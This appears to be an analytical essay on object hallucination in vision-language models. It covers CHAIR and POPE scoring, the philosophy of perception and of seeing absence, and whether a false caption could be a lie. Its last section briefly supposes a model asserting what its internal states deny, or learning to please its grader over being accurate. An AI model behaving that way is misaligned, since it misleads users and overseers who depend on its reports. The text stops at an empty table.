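# Whether preference training can make multimodal models report only what they perceive

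## How vision-language models describe images and how their errors are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and medical scans, and describe a street or a menu to someone who cannot see it. A characteristic mistake of these models is to describe things that the picture does not show. Researchers call this hallucination, using the word more loosely than philosophers do. Object hallucination occurs when a model states that an object is in the image and it is not.

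One remedy developers have tried is preference training, which makes preferred answers likelier than rejected ones. They hope that a model trained to favour accurate descriptions will stop adding objects that are not in the image. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on where in the model the false objects come from and whether the usual error counts would reflect a real improvement.

### From photograph to caption

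*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. A captioning system of the time described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph shows no bench.

That system is long obsolete, but the same photograph can show how a present-day model works. Most present-day models have three components, which *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) sets out in equations. An image encoder divides the picture into $M$ patches and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), giving $u_1, \dots, u_M$. A projector then converts each $u_i$ into an image token $v_i$, a vector of the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens and the vectors for the user's request as one sequence, $S = [V; X]$, where $V$ is the image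 and $X$ the text. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token.

Designs differ in detail. In Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba, the projector compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single image token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so visual information enters at several points. In either design, the encoder is the only source of visual information, so later layers cannot recover details about the space beneath the woman if the encoder's vectors don't contain them.

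The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, so the words of the request, and later those of the caption, take up information from the image tokens. After the last layer, the output layer uses the vector at the final position to score every item in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, selects a word, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the computation for the next word.

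The language prior is the tendency to name what usually appears in such a text or scene, whatever the image shows. It is spread across the weights of the model's layers and output layer, most of which began as parts of a text-only model, whereas the image enters at a single point. The caption's own opening words activate the prior. After "sitting on a", for example, almost the only natural continuation is a seat of some kind, so a model that has produced those words will probably name one.

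In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a picture containing a remote control, a bed and a person, and averaged the scores that the output layer gave to various absent objects during captioning. "TV" and "laptop", which often appear with a remote, scored higher than absent objects that rarely do. They attribute this bias mainly to the output layer, but the scores alone cannot establish that, because each score also depends on the vector the layer receives.

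Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, first from text alone and then from text combined with images. For Qwen3-VL, the second part began by training only the projector on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all components on about two trillion more. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests with good answers, about 1.2 million of them for Qwen3-VL. In preference training, they make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, either by comparing pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or by using a reward that represents the preference.

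Some models don't follow this order. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes a growing interest in introducing images early in the language model's pretraining, which could link vision and language more closely but needs much more paired image and text data. Preference training still tends to come last. *VIVAS* (2026), for example, adds a visual prediction task to pretraining but leaves alignment with human preferences to its final stage.

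### False details and missing images

The bench is a false object. A model might also get an attribute wrong, calling a brown handbag red, or a relation, placing the handbag on the woman's shoulder when it stands at her feet. This division into objects, attributes and relations is the older scheme. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competition for hallucination detectors, sorts errors into invention, mischaracterization of something visible, misreading of text, miscounting, and other errors. The newer scheme usefully separates an invented bench from a low wall that the model mistook for a bench. Under the older scheme both are false objects, although mistaking the wall looks much more like a failure of vision.

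All these errors concern an image that the model received. Suppose instead that the upload fails, the user asks what the woman is sitting on, and the model confidently describes the bench, the phone and the weather. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this a mirage, meaning that the model describes visual content when the input contains no image, without expressing doubt or stating an assumption. They argue that a hallucinating model adds unsupported details to a valid situation, whereas a model producing a mirage is wrong about the situation itself, since there is no image. They found mirages to be common in every frontier model they tested.

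Later work uses the term more broadly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also applies it to blank and unrelated images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for mirage-like answers even when the image is present, by comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the two answers agree, the model may not have used the image. But they may also agree because the model guessed correctly without it, so *Mirage Probes* treats the comparison as a proxy. An advantage of the narrow sense, in which the model receives no image, is that anyone can check it by inspecting the input.

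### CHAIR

Both standard counts measure objects that a model wrongly reports in a supplied image. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018 because the scores then in use, which measured similarity to human-written captions, could miss these errors. CIDEr, one such score, gave 0.87 to the caption that falsely mentioned a bench and 0.54 to another system's entirely accurate caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone".

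CHAIR has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues counted only mentions of the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a large public collection of annotated photographs. Mentions of anything else are not counted, whether they are true or false. A list of synonyms maps "woman" or "player" to "person", and a special rule prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions for that photograph include it.

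The caption with the bench mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is not in the photograph, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/3. The caption's only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. We now assume that the photograph also shows a handbag and add a column for recall, the share of objects in the photograph that the caption mentions.

| Caption | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | Recall |
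|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A woman with a handbag talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | 1/4 | 1 | 3/3 |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A woman | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last caption has a perfect CHAIR score but is nearly useless. A model that moved from the first caption to the last would appear to have stopped hallucinating, yet it might be just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether there is a bench. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> also falls when a caption names one more real object, as the second does, even though that caption still mentions the bench.

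Caption length has had large effects on error rates. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models from that year two near-synonymous requests, one for a short caption and one for a brief description. mPLUG-Owl's captions averaged 36 words under the first request and 99 under the second, and the share with a false object rose from 25% to 77%. Other factors also mattered, since MiniGPT-4 averaged 116 words under the second request but had a false object in only 32% of its captions.

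More recent figures show the trade-off between avoiding false objects and mentioning real ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) compared remedies for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on a benchmark that reports coverage, a form of recall. One method, REVERSE, cut the share of responses with a false object from 35.0% to 10.2%, but coverage fell from 51.7% to 26.9%. The paper's own method, a form of preference training, cut the share to 14.7% and kept coverage at 46.6%. An improvement therefore need not come mostly from leaving objects out, but readers can't tell whether it does from a CHAIR score reported without recall. Some papers, including *FADE* (2026), now report both.

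In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioning model trained in the ordinary way with a version trained to maximise CIDEr. The second version had a higher CIDEr score (117.2 against 107.6), but more of its captions contained a false object (13.6% against 8.4%). The researchers suggest that CIDEr penalised false objects too little. These were small recurrent networks and the reward was not a human preference, but the same explanation would apply to any reward that penalises false objects too little.

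### POPE

Li and colleagues (2023) proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the dependence on length and wording. The tester asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" The original version used 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The tester chooses the absent objects at random (random sampling), by how frequent they are in the whole collection (popular sampling), or by how often they appear with the objects in the picture (adversarial sampling). In the adversarial questions, the language prior therefore favors "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

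Here are six questions about the woman with the phone and the answers of three imaginary models.

| | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cell phone? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Handbag? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bench? | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chair? | no | no | no | yes |
| Car? | no | no | no | yes |
| Accuracy | | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
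| Precision (correct share of "yes" answers) | | 3/4 | 2/2 | 3/6 |
| Recall (share of present objects confirmed) | | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Share of "yes" answers | | 4/6 | 2/6 | 6/6 |

Model B loses a point for not reporting the handbag, so a model gains nothing here by staying silent. Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A asserts too readily and B too reluctantly. They may differ only in their answer threshold, the amount of evidence a model needs before it asserts that something is there. Model C ignores the picture and still has an F1 of 0.67, so the share of "yes" answers should be reported alongside the main score.

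Some real models behaved like Model C. In 2023 MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and LLaVA answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on the set. This bias weakens the claim that POPE's results are stable when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues tried four wordings and found that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. But the four F1 scores lay between 66.7% and 68.7%, and a model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7% under any wording. Their check of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 is better evidence for POPE. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five.

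The labels are a bigger problem. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and a further 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Most of the errors marked an absent object as present, so the original labels favoured models that tend to answer "yes". With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on average F1. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 answers given after a single look at the picture counted as wrong under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

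### What researchers use now

CHAIR and POPE are old benchmarks, but work on reducing hallucination still reports them, as *RVSD* (2026) does, because they allow comparison with earlier methods. POPE is nearly saturated as a test of current models. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models score above 90% on both present and absent objects, and they recommend adding DASH-B, which has harder absent objects. Papers also commonly report HallusionBench with them. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes it as having 346 images and 1,129 questions in control groups. The paired questions in each group help to show whether an answer depends on the image or the language prior.

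Newer tests evaluate whole answers. The multimodal part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has about 1,500 questions and requires that a response be both correct and complete enough to help the user, so a model gains little by leaving things out. SHROOM-Visions uses 20,000 responses in four languages, in which annotators marked the exact text that is false. People wrote 1,600 of these responses with deliberate errors, so that the test stays useful as the models that produced the rest become outdated. Finding such errors automatically is still hard. Vázquez and colleagues report that the best systems' markings overlapped with the annotators' by about half.

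### Perception, honesty or calibration

Each of these tests would count the bench as an error, but none would show why the model wrote it. The model's internal states might carry little or no sign of a bench, so that the mention came from the language prior. Or they might contain a representation of absence, meaning a state that itself indicates that no bench is there. Experiments could address each possibility.

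- **Perception:** do the model's internal states lack the information needed to tell whether the photograph contains a bench?
- **Honesty:** do those states indicate that there is no bench while the caption asserts one?
- **Calibration:** does the model have some evidence either way, but assert the bench with more confidence than its record of being right would justify?

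## What philosophy says about perceiving, misperceiving and seeing an absence

Whether the false bench counts as a failure of perception depends on what perceiving involves. Philosophers have long debated this about human perception, and they distinguish several kinds of case that AI researchers all call "hallucination". They also disagree about whether people can see that something is missing or have to infer it. That debate bears directly on how a model could answer a question about an object that is not in the picture.

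### Perceiving, illusion and hallucination

Suppose Ruth looks into a study. If she sees a white lamp on the desk and it looks white, her experience is veridical, meaning that she perceives a real object and it appears as it is. If odd lighting makes the white lamp look yellow, she has an illusion, because she still perceives a real object but it appears different from how it is. If there is no lamp, but her experience seems to her exactly like seeing one, she has a hallucination.

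These definitions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), which adds that hallucinations in this sense are merely possible cases in which Ruth could not tell her experience from a real perception by introspection, unlike the hallucinations that drugs or illness produce. Most philosophers accept that such cases are possible, though a few dispute it.

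The argument from hallucination turns these cases against the everyday belief that seeing puts people in direct contact with the things around them:

1. When Ruth hallucinates a lamp, she is not in direct contact with a lamp.
2. The same account of experience must apply to hallucinating a lamp and to seeing one.
3. Therefore, even when Ruth sees a lamp, she is not in direct contact with it.

Almost everyone agrees that when Ruth hallucinates a lamp, she is not in contact with one. Philosophers disagree about whether her two experiences must have the same nature because she cannot tell them apart.

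Common-factor views hold that the two experiences have something in common, but differ over what it is. Sense-datum theorists said that Ruth is aware of a white, lamp-shaped mental object in both cases. Most philosophers gave this up in the second half of the twentieth century, partly because such objects are hard to fit into a physical world. Intentionalists say that both experiences represent a white lamp on the desk, and that a representation, like a sentence, can be false. On their view, Ruth sees the lamp when her experience represents it and the lamp has caused that experience in the normal way, even though she could have had the same kind of experience without the lamp.

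Disjunctivists deny that the two experiences have the same nature. J.M. Hinton set out the position in 1967 and 1973, and Paul Snowdon, John McDowell and M.G.F. Martin developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), Hinton took a statement about how things look to Ruth to mean that either she is seeing a lamp or she is having an illusion or hallucination of one. The statement does not report a further mental event common to all these cases. Many disjunctivists are also naive realists, who hold that when Ruth sees the lamp, it is a constituent of her experience, so that experience could not have occurred without it. Others focus more on knowledge, and argue that seeing the lamp gives Ruth better grounds for believing in it than a perfect hallucination would.

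Their opponents reply with a causal argument. If a scientist produced in Ruth's brain exactly the state that light from the lamp would have produced, and the same immediate cause has the same effect, she would have the same kind of experience with or without a lamp. Martin answers that the lamp is part of the seeing as well as a cause of it, so no brain state alone guarantees that seeing occurs.

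The argument can also run in the other direction. Whatever the brain state produces during the hallucination, it also produces when Ruth sees a real lamp. If that is enough to explain why a lamp seems to be there, the fact that the real lamp is a constituent of her experience seems to explain nothing more. Martin responds by denying that the hallucination has a positive nature of its own. On his view, it is a hallucination of a lamp only because Ruth cannot tell it, by introspection, from seeing one, so it is defined by reference to really seeing a lamp. Much of the later debate has been about whether such a negative account can be right. Fish (2017), in *Disjunctivism*, also records the objection that the theory conflicts with the findings and assumptions of the psychology of vision.

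### Seeing a lamp and seeing that there is one

Ruth might see the lamp and take it for a vase. In 1969 the American philosopher Fred Dretske introduced a distinction between non-epistemic and epistemic seeing. Ruth sees the lamp non-epistemically because it looks some way to her and stands out from its surroundings, whatever she believes about it. To see it epistemically, she would have to see *that* there is a lamp on the desk, and so come to know this by looking. Baker-Hytch (2025), in *Experiences of Absence that Get the World Right*, gives the example of someone who sees an ammonite without believing that it is one.

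A wrong answer about the lamp therefore doesn't show that Ruth failed to see it. She may have seen it without recognising it.

### Whether expectation changes what people see

Suppose Ruth expects a lamp because the desk has always had one, and at dusk she reports a lamp where there is a tall vase. Her expectation may have made the vase look like a lamp. Or the vase may have looked like an indistinct upright shape, which she took for a lamp because she expected one. Philosophers including Susanna Siegel have asked which of these happens. An effect on the experience itself is usually called cognitive penetration. The answer matters for what Ruth is entitled to believe, because if her expectation can make something look like a lamp, that look is poor evidence that the expectation was right.

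The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that knowing the truth can fail to change how something looks. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. But years of seeing lamps on desks may affect vision more than being told a fact does. *Constructing Experience*, a book on attention and prediction, describes research in which expecting a stimulus sometimes led people to perceive it when it was absent.

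A natural way to test whether expectation penetrates perception is to compare two people who look at the same scene with different expectations. Voltolini (2024) points out in *Perceptual Experiences of (Depicted) Absence* that if expectation does penetrate perception, the scene should look different to them. But researchers learn how the scene looks to people from what they report, and the reports might differ only because their judgements do.

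### Seeing that something is missing

Ruth and Daniel look into the study on a day when someone has moved the lamp to another room. Ruth has come for a book and doesn't think about lamps. Daniel has come to borrow the lamp and notices at once that it is gone. Ruth doesn't see a lamp either, but she doesn't notice its absence. If someone asks her that evening whether there was a lamp on the desk, she should say she doesn't know, since she might well have overlooked it.

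Jean-Paul Sartre described an experience like Daniel's in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He arrives late at a café to meet Pierre, looks round the room, and seems to see that Pierre is not there. The Indian Philosophy Blog's *Seeing absence* (2020) notes that long before Sartre, Sanskrit philosophers of the Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya schools discussed absence (*abhāva*) in strikingly similar terms. Everyone in the present debate agrees that Daniel can see *that* the lamp is gone. They disagree about whether he can see its absence the way he would see a lamp, or learns of it through some other mental state.

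Anna Farennikova argues that people literally see absences. In her best-known example, someone leaves a laptop on a café table, steps outside, and on returning has an immediate impression that it is gone, with no sense of having reasoned about it. *Seeing Absences* explains this as a mismatch between the scene and an image of the missing object supplied by visual working memory. Because the image and the scene are both visual and the comparison happens within perception, Farennikova counts the result as perception too. Surprise isn't necessary, since a traveller who pictures trees can see that a desert has none even though he expected none.

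Roy Sorensen's case begins with darkness and shadows. In his 2004 paper "We See in the Dark", quoted by Futility Closet (2015), a sighted explorer and a blind companion stand in a completely dark cave. Only the explorer can tell by looking that the cave is dark, so failing to see anything is different from seeing that it is dark. But the example does not settle the case of the lamp, because darkness fills the explorer's whole view, while the lamp is one of countless things missing from the study. In *Empty Space, Silence, and Absence*, Gow argues that even experiences of empty space and silence are not experiences of absence, so they cannot support the claim that people perceive absences.

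Baker-Hytch collects further arguments on this side. Infants and animals seem to detect absences without sophisticated concepts. Something can also look absent to people who know it is there, as the North Tower of the World Trade Center did to New Yorkers looking at the night skyline when it lost its electricity in 1993. In 1911, Parisians queued to look at the empty place on the wall where the *Mona Lisa* had hung before it was stolen. Baker-Hytch observes that this last argument is weak, since the visitors may simply have wanted to stand where the painting had been.

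**Objections and intermediate views.** Perceiving something normally requires that it cause the experience, and it is hard to see how a lamp that isn't there could cause anything. It is also not obvious that noticing an absence changes how things look. If Farennikova's café customer had taken the laptop with her, she would have come back to the same empty table and noticed nothing odd, but the table might have looked no different.

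The simplest alternative is that Daniel sees a bare desk and forms a belief that the lamp is missing. This view has few defenders, because his impression that the lamp is missing seems to come before any reasoning and can outlast the belief. If a magician tells him that the lamp is still there, hidden by mirrors, it will still seem to him to be missing. Laura Gow therefore proposes that he has an "intellectual seeming", which can persist when a person knows better. She compares this to the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents still seems the right price for the ball, even to people who know it is five cents. *Absence and objectivity* (Ordóñez Angulo, 2024) discusses Gow's position alongside that of Stephen Mumford, who calls the experience of absence a useful illusion in which a person takes an inference for a perception.

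Jean-Rémy Martin and Jérôme Dokic suggest that a feeling of surprise explains the experience of absence instead. In *Touching Voids*, Cavedon-Taylor objects that a patient who feels the gap left by an extracted tooth may not be surprised, and uses the same case against Farennikova's mismatch account.

Voltolini keeps part of the perceptual view and avoids the causal problem. When the lamp is gone, Daniel sees a patch of desk that the lamp used to hide. The newly visible wood causes his experience, and "seeing the lamp's absence" only describes that change. Daniel must remember the earlier scene to have this experience, and Voltolini extends the requirement to pictures. A later painter added veils to the nude in Artemisia Gentileschi's *Allegory of Inclination*, and a digital reconstruction shows her without them. On Voltolini's account, only a viewer who already knows the veiled figure can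 perceive the veils' absence in the reconstruction.

**Absence as an inference from failing to see.** The psychologist Matan Mazor gives the fullest version of the opposing view in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*. On this account, Daniel can conclude that the study has no lamp only if he doesn't see one and believes he would have seen one if it were there. That belief is as much about his own eyesight and attention as about the study. He need not be aware of it or able to put it into words.

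Probability theory shows how much depends on this belief. Let $p$ be the probability, before Daniel looks, that a lamp is on the desk, and $d$ the probability that he would notice it if it were. If he never imagines lamps, then

$$P(\text{no lamp} \mid \text{none noticed}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p(1-d)}$$

If a lamp is as likely as not ($p = 0.5$) and he has a clear view ($d = 0.95$), not noticing one makes it 95% likely that there is none. After a careless glance ($d = 0.2$), the probability is only 56%. If he could not have noticed a lamp at all ($d = 0$), it stays at 50%. A strong expectation of a lamp also matters. If nine desks in ten have one, not noticing a lamp even with a clear view raises the probability of absence only from 10% to 69%.

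Experiments on visual search support Mazor. People looking for an orange item among red and green ones find it immediately, however many items there are, because it stands out. They are equally quick to say that there is no orange item, although nothing stands out then. They seem to rely on knowing that an orange item would have caught their eye. An inverted N among ordinary Ns also stands out immediately, but when it is missing people search item by item before answering "no", apparently because they do not know how easily they would have noticed it.

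In tests with faint images, people are also slower and less confident when they correctly report that nothing was there than when they correctly report that something was. This counts against using how immediate an absence feels as evidence that we perceive it, but not against every theory that we perceive absences. Mazor accepts that perception involves inference, so an absence could be both inferred and perceived.

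The remaining disagreement is about what the inference requires. If a waiter stands in front of the café table, the scene doesn't match the owner's image of her laptop, yet she does not conclude that the laptop has gone. Farennikova could answer that the image adjusts for the waiter, but that adjustment already uses knowledge of what the owner can and cannot see from where she is, which Mazor says she needs. His argument seems stronger on this point.

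A person can also be right about an absence by luck. In one of Baker-Hytch's examples, a thief takes an ornament from Bill's white bedroom wall during the night. Bill wakes up and is struck by its absence, but he has just developed a blind spot that would have hidden the ornament anyway. By Sorensen's condition, Bill doesn't see the absence, because he would need a viewpoint from which he would have seen the ornament if it had been there.

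Baker-Hytch thinks that condition is too strict. Suppose a thief has taken Lucy's grandfather clock, and would otherwise have put a perfect trick screen in front of it. Lucy would not have seen the clock even if it were still there, yet she has a clear view of the empty hallway and seems to be right, and not by luck. Baker-Hytch proposes instead that the things actually in view must cause an accurate experience in a way that could not easily have gone wrong.

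### Whether a model perceives at all

The philosophical definitions concern conscious experience, and a model's captions don't show that it has any. Researchers who write about perception in models usually use a less demanding definition. The survey *From Perception to Cognition* (2025) defines perception as the ability to extract relevant visual information from an image, encode it in meaningful representations and align these with the text.

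Functional perception, as the term is used here, requires somewhat less. A model functionally perceives a lamp in a photograph if its internal states hold information about the lamp in a form that later processing can use. The image file also holds that information, but only as pixel values that the language model cannot read. Readers who think only conscious beings perceive can replace "perceives" with "registers" without changing any of the experiments.

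*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) raises an objection that this substitution does not resolve. It argues that multimodal models only appear grounded in what they see, because they produce plausible text but reason over vectors detached from perceptual reality and lack internal perceptual models. Its evidence includes a 2024 study in which GPT-4V relied mostly on associations from text rather than the image when predicting people's perceptual judgements.

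This shows that a model can give a sensible answer about an image while making little use of it, but it doesn't show that models in general do this. GPT-4V is an old model, and knowledge from text can help a great deal in predicting how people will judge something. As the previous section reported, Neuhaus and Hein found that many models score above 90% on POPE's questions about both present and absent objects. The questions have the same wording in both cases, so a model that ignored the picture could not do this. Current models therefore functionally perceive many common objects, though we can't tell from an average score whether a particular model registered a particular lamp.

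### How far the distinctions apply to models

If a model calls a vase in a photograph a lamp, the error resembles an illusion, because something in the image prompted it. If it reports a lamp on a bare desk, the error is closer to a hallucination.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because a hallucination in philosophy is an experience, whereas a model's is a statement. If Ruth says "there's a lamp" about a bare desk, she might be hallucinating, but she might also see the desk clearly and be guessing, repeating what she remembers or lying. A model's false caption leaves the same possibilities open, and the next section discusses lying and related behavior. A model's accuracy is also judged against its input rather than the scene itself, so a model that reports the lamp in a doctored photograph is correct even if the real desk was bare.

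In a mirage, the model receives no image, so it has no image tokens to stand in for a sensory experience. A mirage is therefore more like Ruth describing the study without having opened the door than like a hallucination, though it may look like the purest case of one.

**Common factors and disjunctivism.** Engineers can run on a model the experiment that philosophers only imagine running on Ruth's brain. They can record the image tokens that a photograph of a lamp produces and feed them to the language model later, without the photograph. Every later computation will be the same, and so will the probability of every caption. The model's internal states are therefore enough to predict what it writes. A disjunctivist could accept this and still insist that only the first run relates the model to a photograph, because disjunctivism does not claim that a brain scan would reveal the difference.

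Philosophers stipulate that the subject of a perfect hallucination cannot tell it from seeing, but researchers have to measure whether the internal states behind a model's false report of a lamp match those behind a true one. If the states differ, a detector of false captions could use the difference, but the difference would not vindicate disjunctivism.

**Seeing and seeing that.** Dretske's distinction between seeing an object and seeing that something is so has a useful counterpart in models. A model's internal states might separate a lamp from the desk and wall behind it even if the model doesn't classify it as a lamp or mention it. POPE tests the counterpart of seeing that something is so, because its questions are about whether an object is present. A wrong "no" could mean either that the model lacked information about the lamp or that it didn't use it. A correct "yes" is also weak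 evidence on its own, because seeing that there is a lamp means knowing it by looking, and a model that always answers "yes" will be right whenever there is a lamp. Dretske's requirement that the object look some way to the viewer has no counterpart in models.

The language prior corresponds to Ruth's expectation, and for some models the design partly answers Siegel's question. The standard image encoder processes the photograph without access to the user's words, so a request that mentions a lamp cannot change the vectors it produces. If the image comes before the request, and each position in the language model draws only on earlier positions, the request cannot change the language model's states at the image tokens either. It can only affect how later positions use those states. Text placed before the image can influence them. The encoder also acquires expectations in training, and may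 have learned that desks and lamps tend to appear together.

The comparison with human vision becomes doubtful beyond the encoder, because the same layers of the language model process both image tokens and words, with no clear boundary between perception and judgement. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) shows why behaviour alone can't establish which of the two caused an error. Its test images look like well-known visual illusions but are not illusions, and people easily judge them correctly. Vision-language models still reported illusions in them. The models may have encoded the images wrongly, or they may have encoded them correctly and then given the answer that usually accompanies such pictures.

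**Absence.** Ruth and Daniel correspond to two conditions that are easy to confuse in a model. The first is the lack of a presence signal, where the model's internal states carry little or no sign of a lamp. The second is the representation of absence described in the previous section. Either could lead the model to answer "no" about a photograph of a bare desk, but a photograph in which an open door hides the desk can distinguish them.

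| Photograph | Presence signal for a lamp | Representation that the desk has no lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the desk | strong | weak |
| Bare desk in plain view | weak | strong |
| Desk behind an open door | weak | weak |

A model with only a presence signal would treat the bare desk and the obscured desk alike. One that represents absence would distinguish them, as the café customer does when the waiter blocks her view. A classifier trained on the model's internal states to tell lamps from bare desks could succeed by using the presence signal alone, so its success would not show that the model represents absence.

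Mazor gives a reason to expect such representations to be rare. He doubts that the brain has neurons for the absence of cats, since they would be firing almost all the time, along with neurons for the absence of zebra stripes and of one's grandmother. A model captioning a photograph likewise has no evident need to represent everything the photograph lacks. The question "Is there a lamp on the desk?" names one object to look for, much as Daniel's errand did, so a model might represent the lamp's absence when answering it but not when writing a caption. The analogy with neurons is loose, though, because a network can spread one piece of information across many units without reserving a unit for each missing object.

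Voltolini's account of seeing an absence hardly applies to a single photograph, because the model has no earlier view to compare it with. Mazor's account applies better. On that account, a model would need some indication of whether it would have registered a lamp, given the size of the desk in the picture, the lighting and anything in the way, to answer "no" with good reason. Bill's blind spot also has a counterpart in models. A model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a giraffe in the study may be relying on the language prior, in which case it would have given the same answer if a giraffe had been there.

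The difference also limits what preference training could achieve. If the states that reach the output layer are the same for the bare desk and the obscured one, adjusting that layer cannot make the model output "there is no lamp" for one and "I can't see the desk" for the other. Training would have to change earlier layers so that they preserve the difference between the photographs. If the states already differ, training might only need to make the answer depend on that difference.

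## What would make a false description dishonest

Suppose Daniel phones Ruth, who has just come out of the study, and asks whether the lamp is still on the desk. The desk is bare, but Ruth tells him the lamp is there. Whether her answer is dishonest depends on why she gave it.

She may have mistaken a vase for the lamp, an ordinary error. She may not remember the desk at all, but sincerely believe she saw the lamp because her memory fills in what usually stands there. Psychologists call this confabulation. Or perhaps she never looked and doesn't care, and only wants to sound sure. Or she saw the bare desk and lied because she had borrowed the lamp herself.

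### Lies and bullshit

On the traditional philosophical account, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend someone else to believe it. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent, because people can lie without hoping to convince anyone. For example, a boy with chocolate on his face may tell a teacher who watched him eat the cake that he didn't eat it. Both accounts require the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

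The Ruth who never looked has no such belief. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he says that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter may not mean to deceive anyone about the facts, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." Ruth presents herself as reporting what she saw, so she would be bullshitting even if the lamp were there.

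In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that language models produce bullshit. They distinguish a soft kind, which requires only indifference to truth, from a hard kind, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces the soft kind whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to continue text in a convincingly human way, regardless of accuracy. They are less confident that it produces the hard kind, because that depends on whether a system's function can count as an intention.

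One critic published a reply in the same journal and summarised it in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. The critic says the argument misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying Frankfurt's category to a system that is not an agent.

That objection is stronger against hard bullshit than against soft bullshit, which by definition needs no intentions. But the definition also makes soft bullshit less useful as a diagnosis, because if a lack of intentions is enough, everything a model writes is bullshit, including its accurate captions. The term therefore cannot explain why one caption mentions a bench that isn't in the image and another caption is accurate.

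The claim about design is also incomplete because it covers only training to predict text. Developers now add stages that reward models for correct answers or for admitting failure. A model trained this way might still learn to please whoever grades it rather than to be accurate.

Researchers can directly test whether a model is indifferent to an image by removing a lamp from a photograph and checking whether the model's description changes. Many models score too well on POPE to be indifferent to images in general, but a model could still ignore the image on a particular question and answer from its language prior.

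### What could count as a model's belief

A model that reports a lamp is lying only if something about it counts as a belief that there is no lamp. Researchers could look for a readable internal state, consistent answers, or a state that guides behaviour.

To find a readable state, researchers would train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's internal states. If the probe can distinguish bare desks from desks with lamps, those states contain the information, but the model might never use it.

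To test consistency, researchers would ask the model whether there is a lamp, whether the desk is empty and what is on it. Agreement between the answers rules out a simple habit of answering "yes", but not the language prior, which could produce the same "no" about a giraffe however the question is worded.

To find out whether a state guides behaviour, researchers would change it and see whether the model's answers change too. A state that guides behaviour is closest to what people usually mean by a belief. If Ruth believes the lamp is gone, she will say so when she has no reason to mislead, and she won't reach for its switch.

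The criteria can disagree, as these imaginary cases show.

| Case | Can a probe read the absence? | Do all wordings get the same answer? | Does changing the state change any answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
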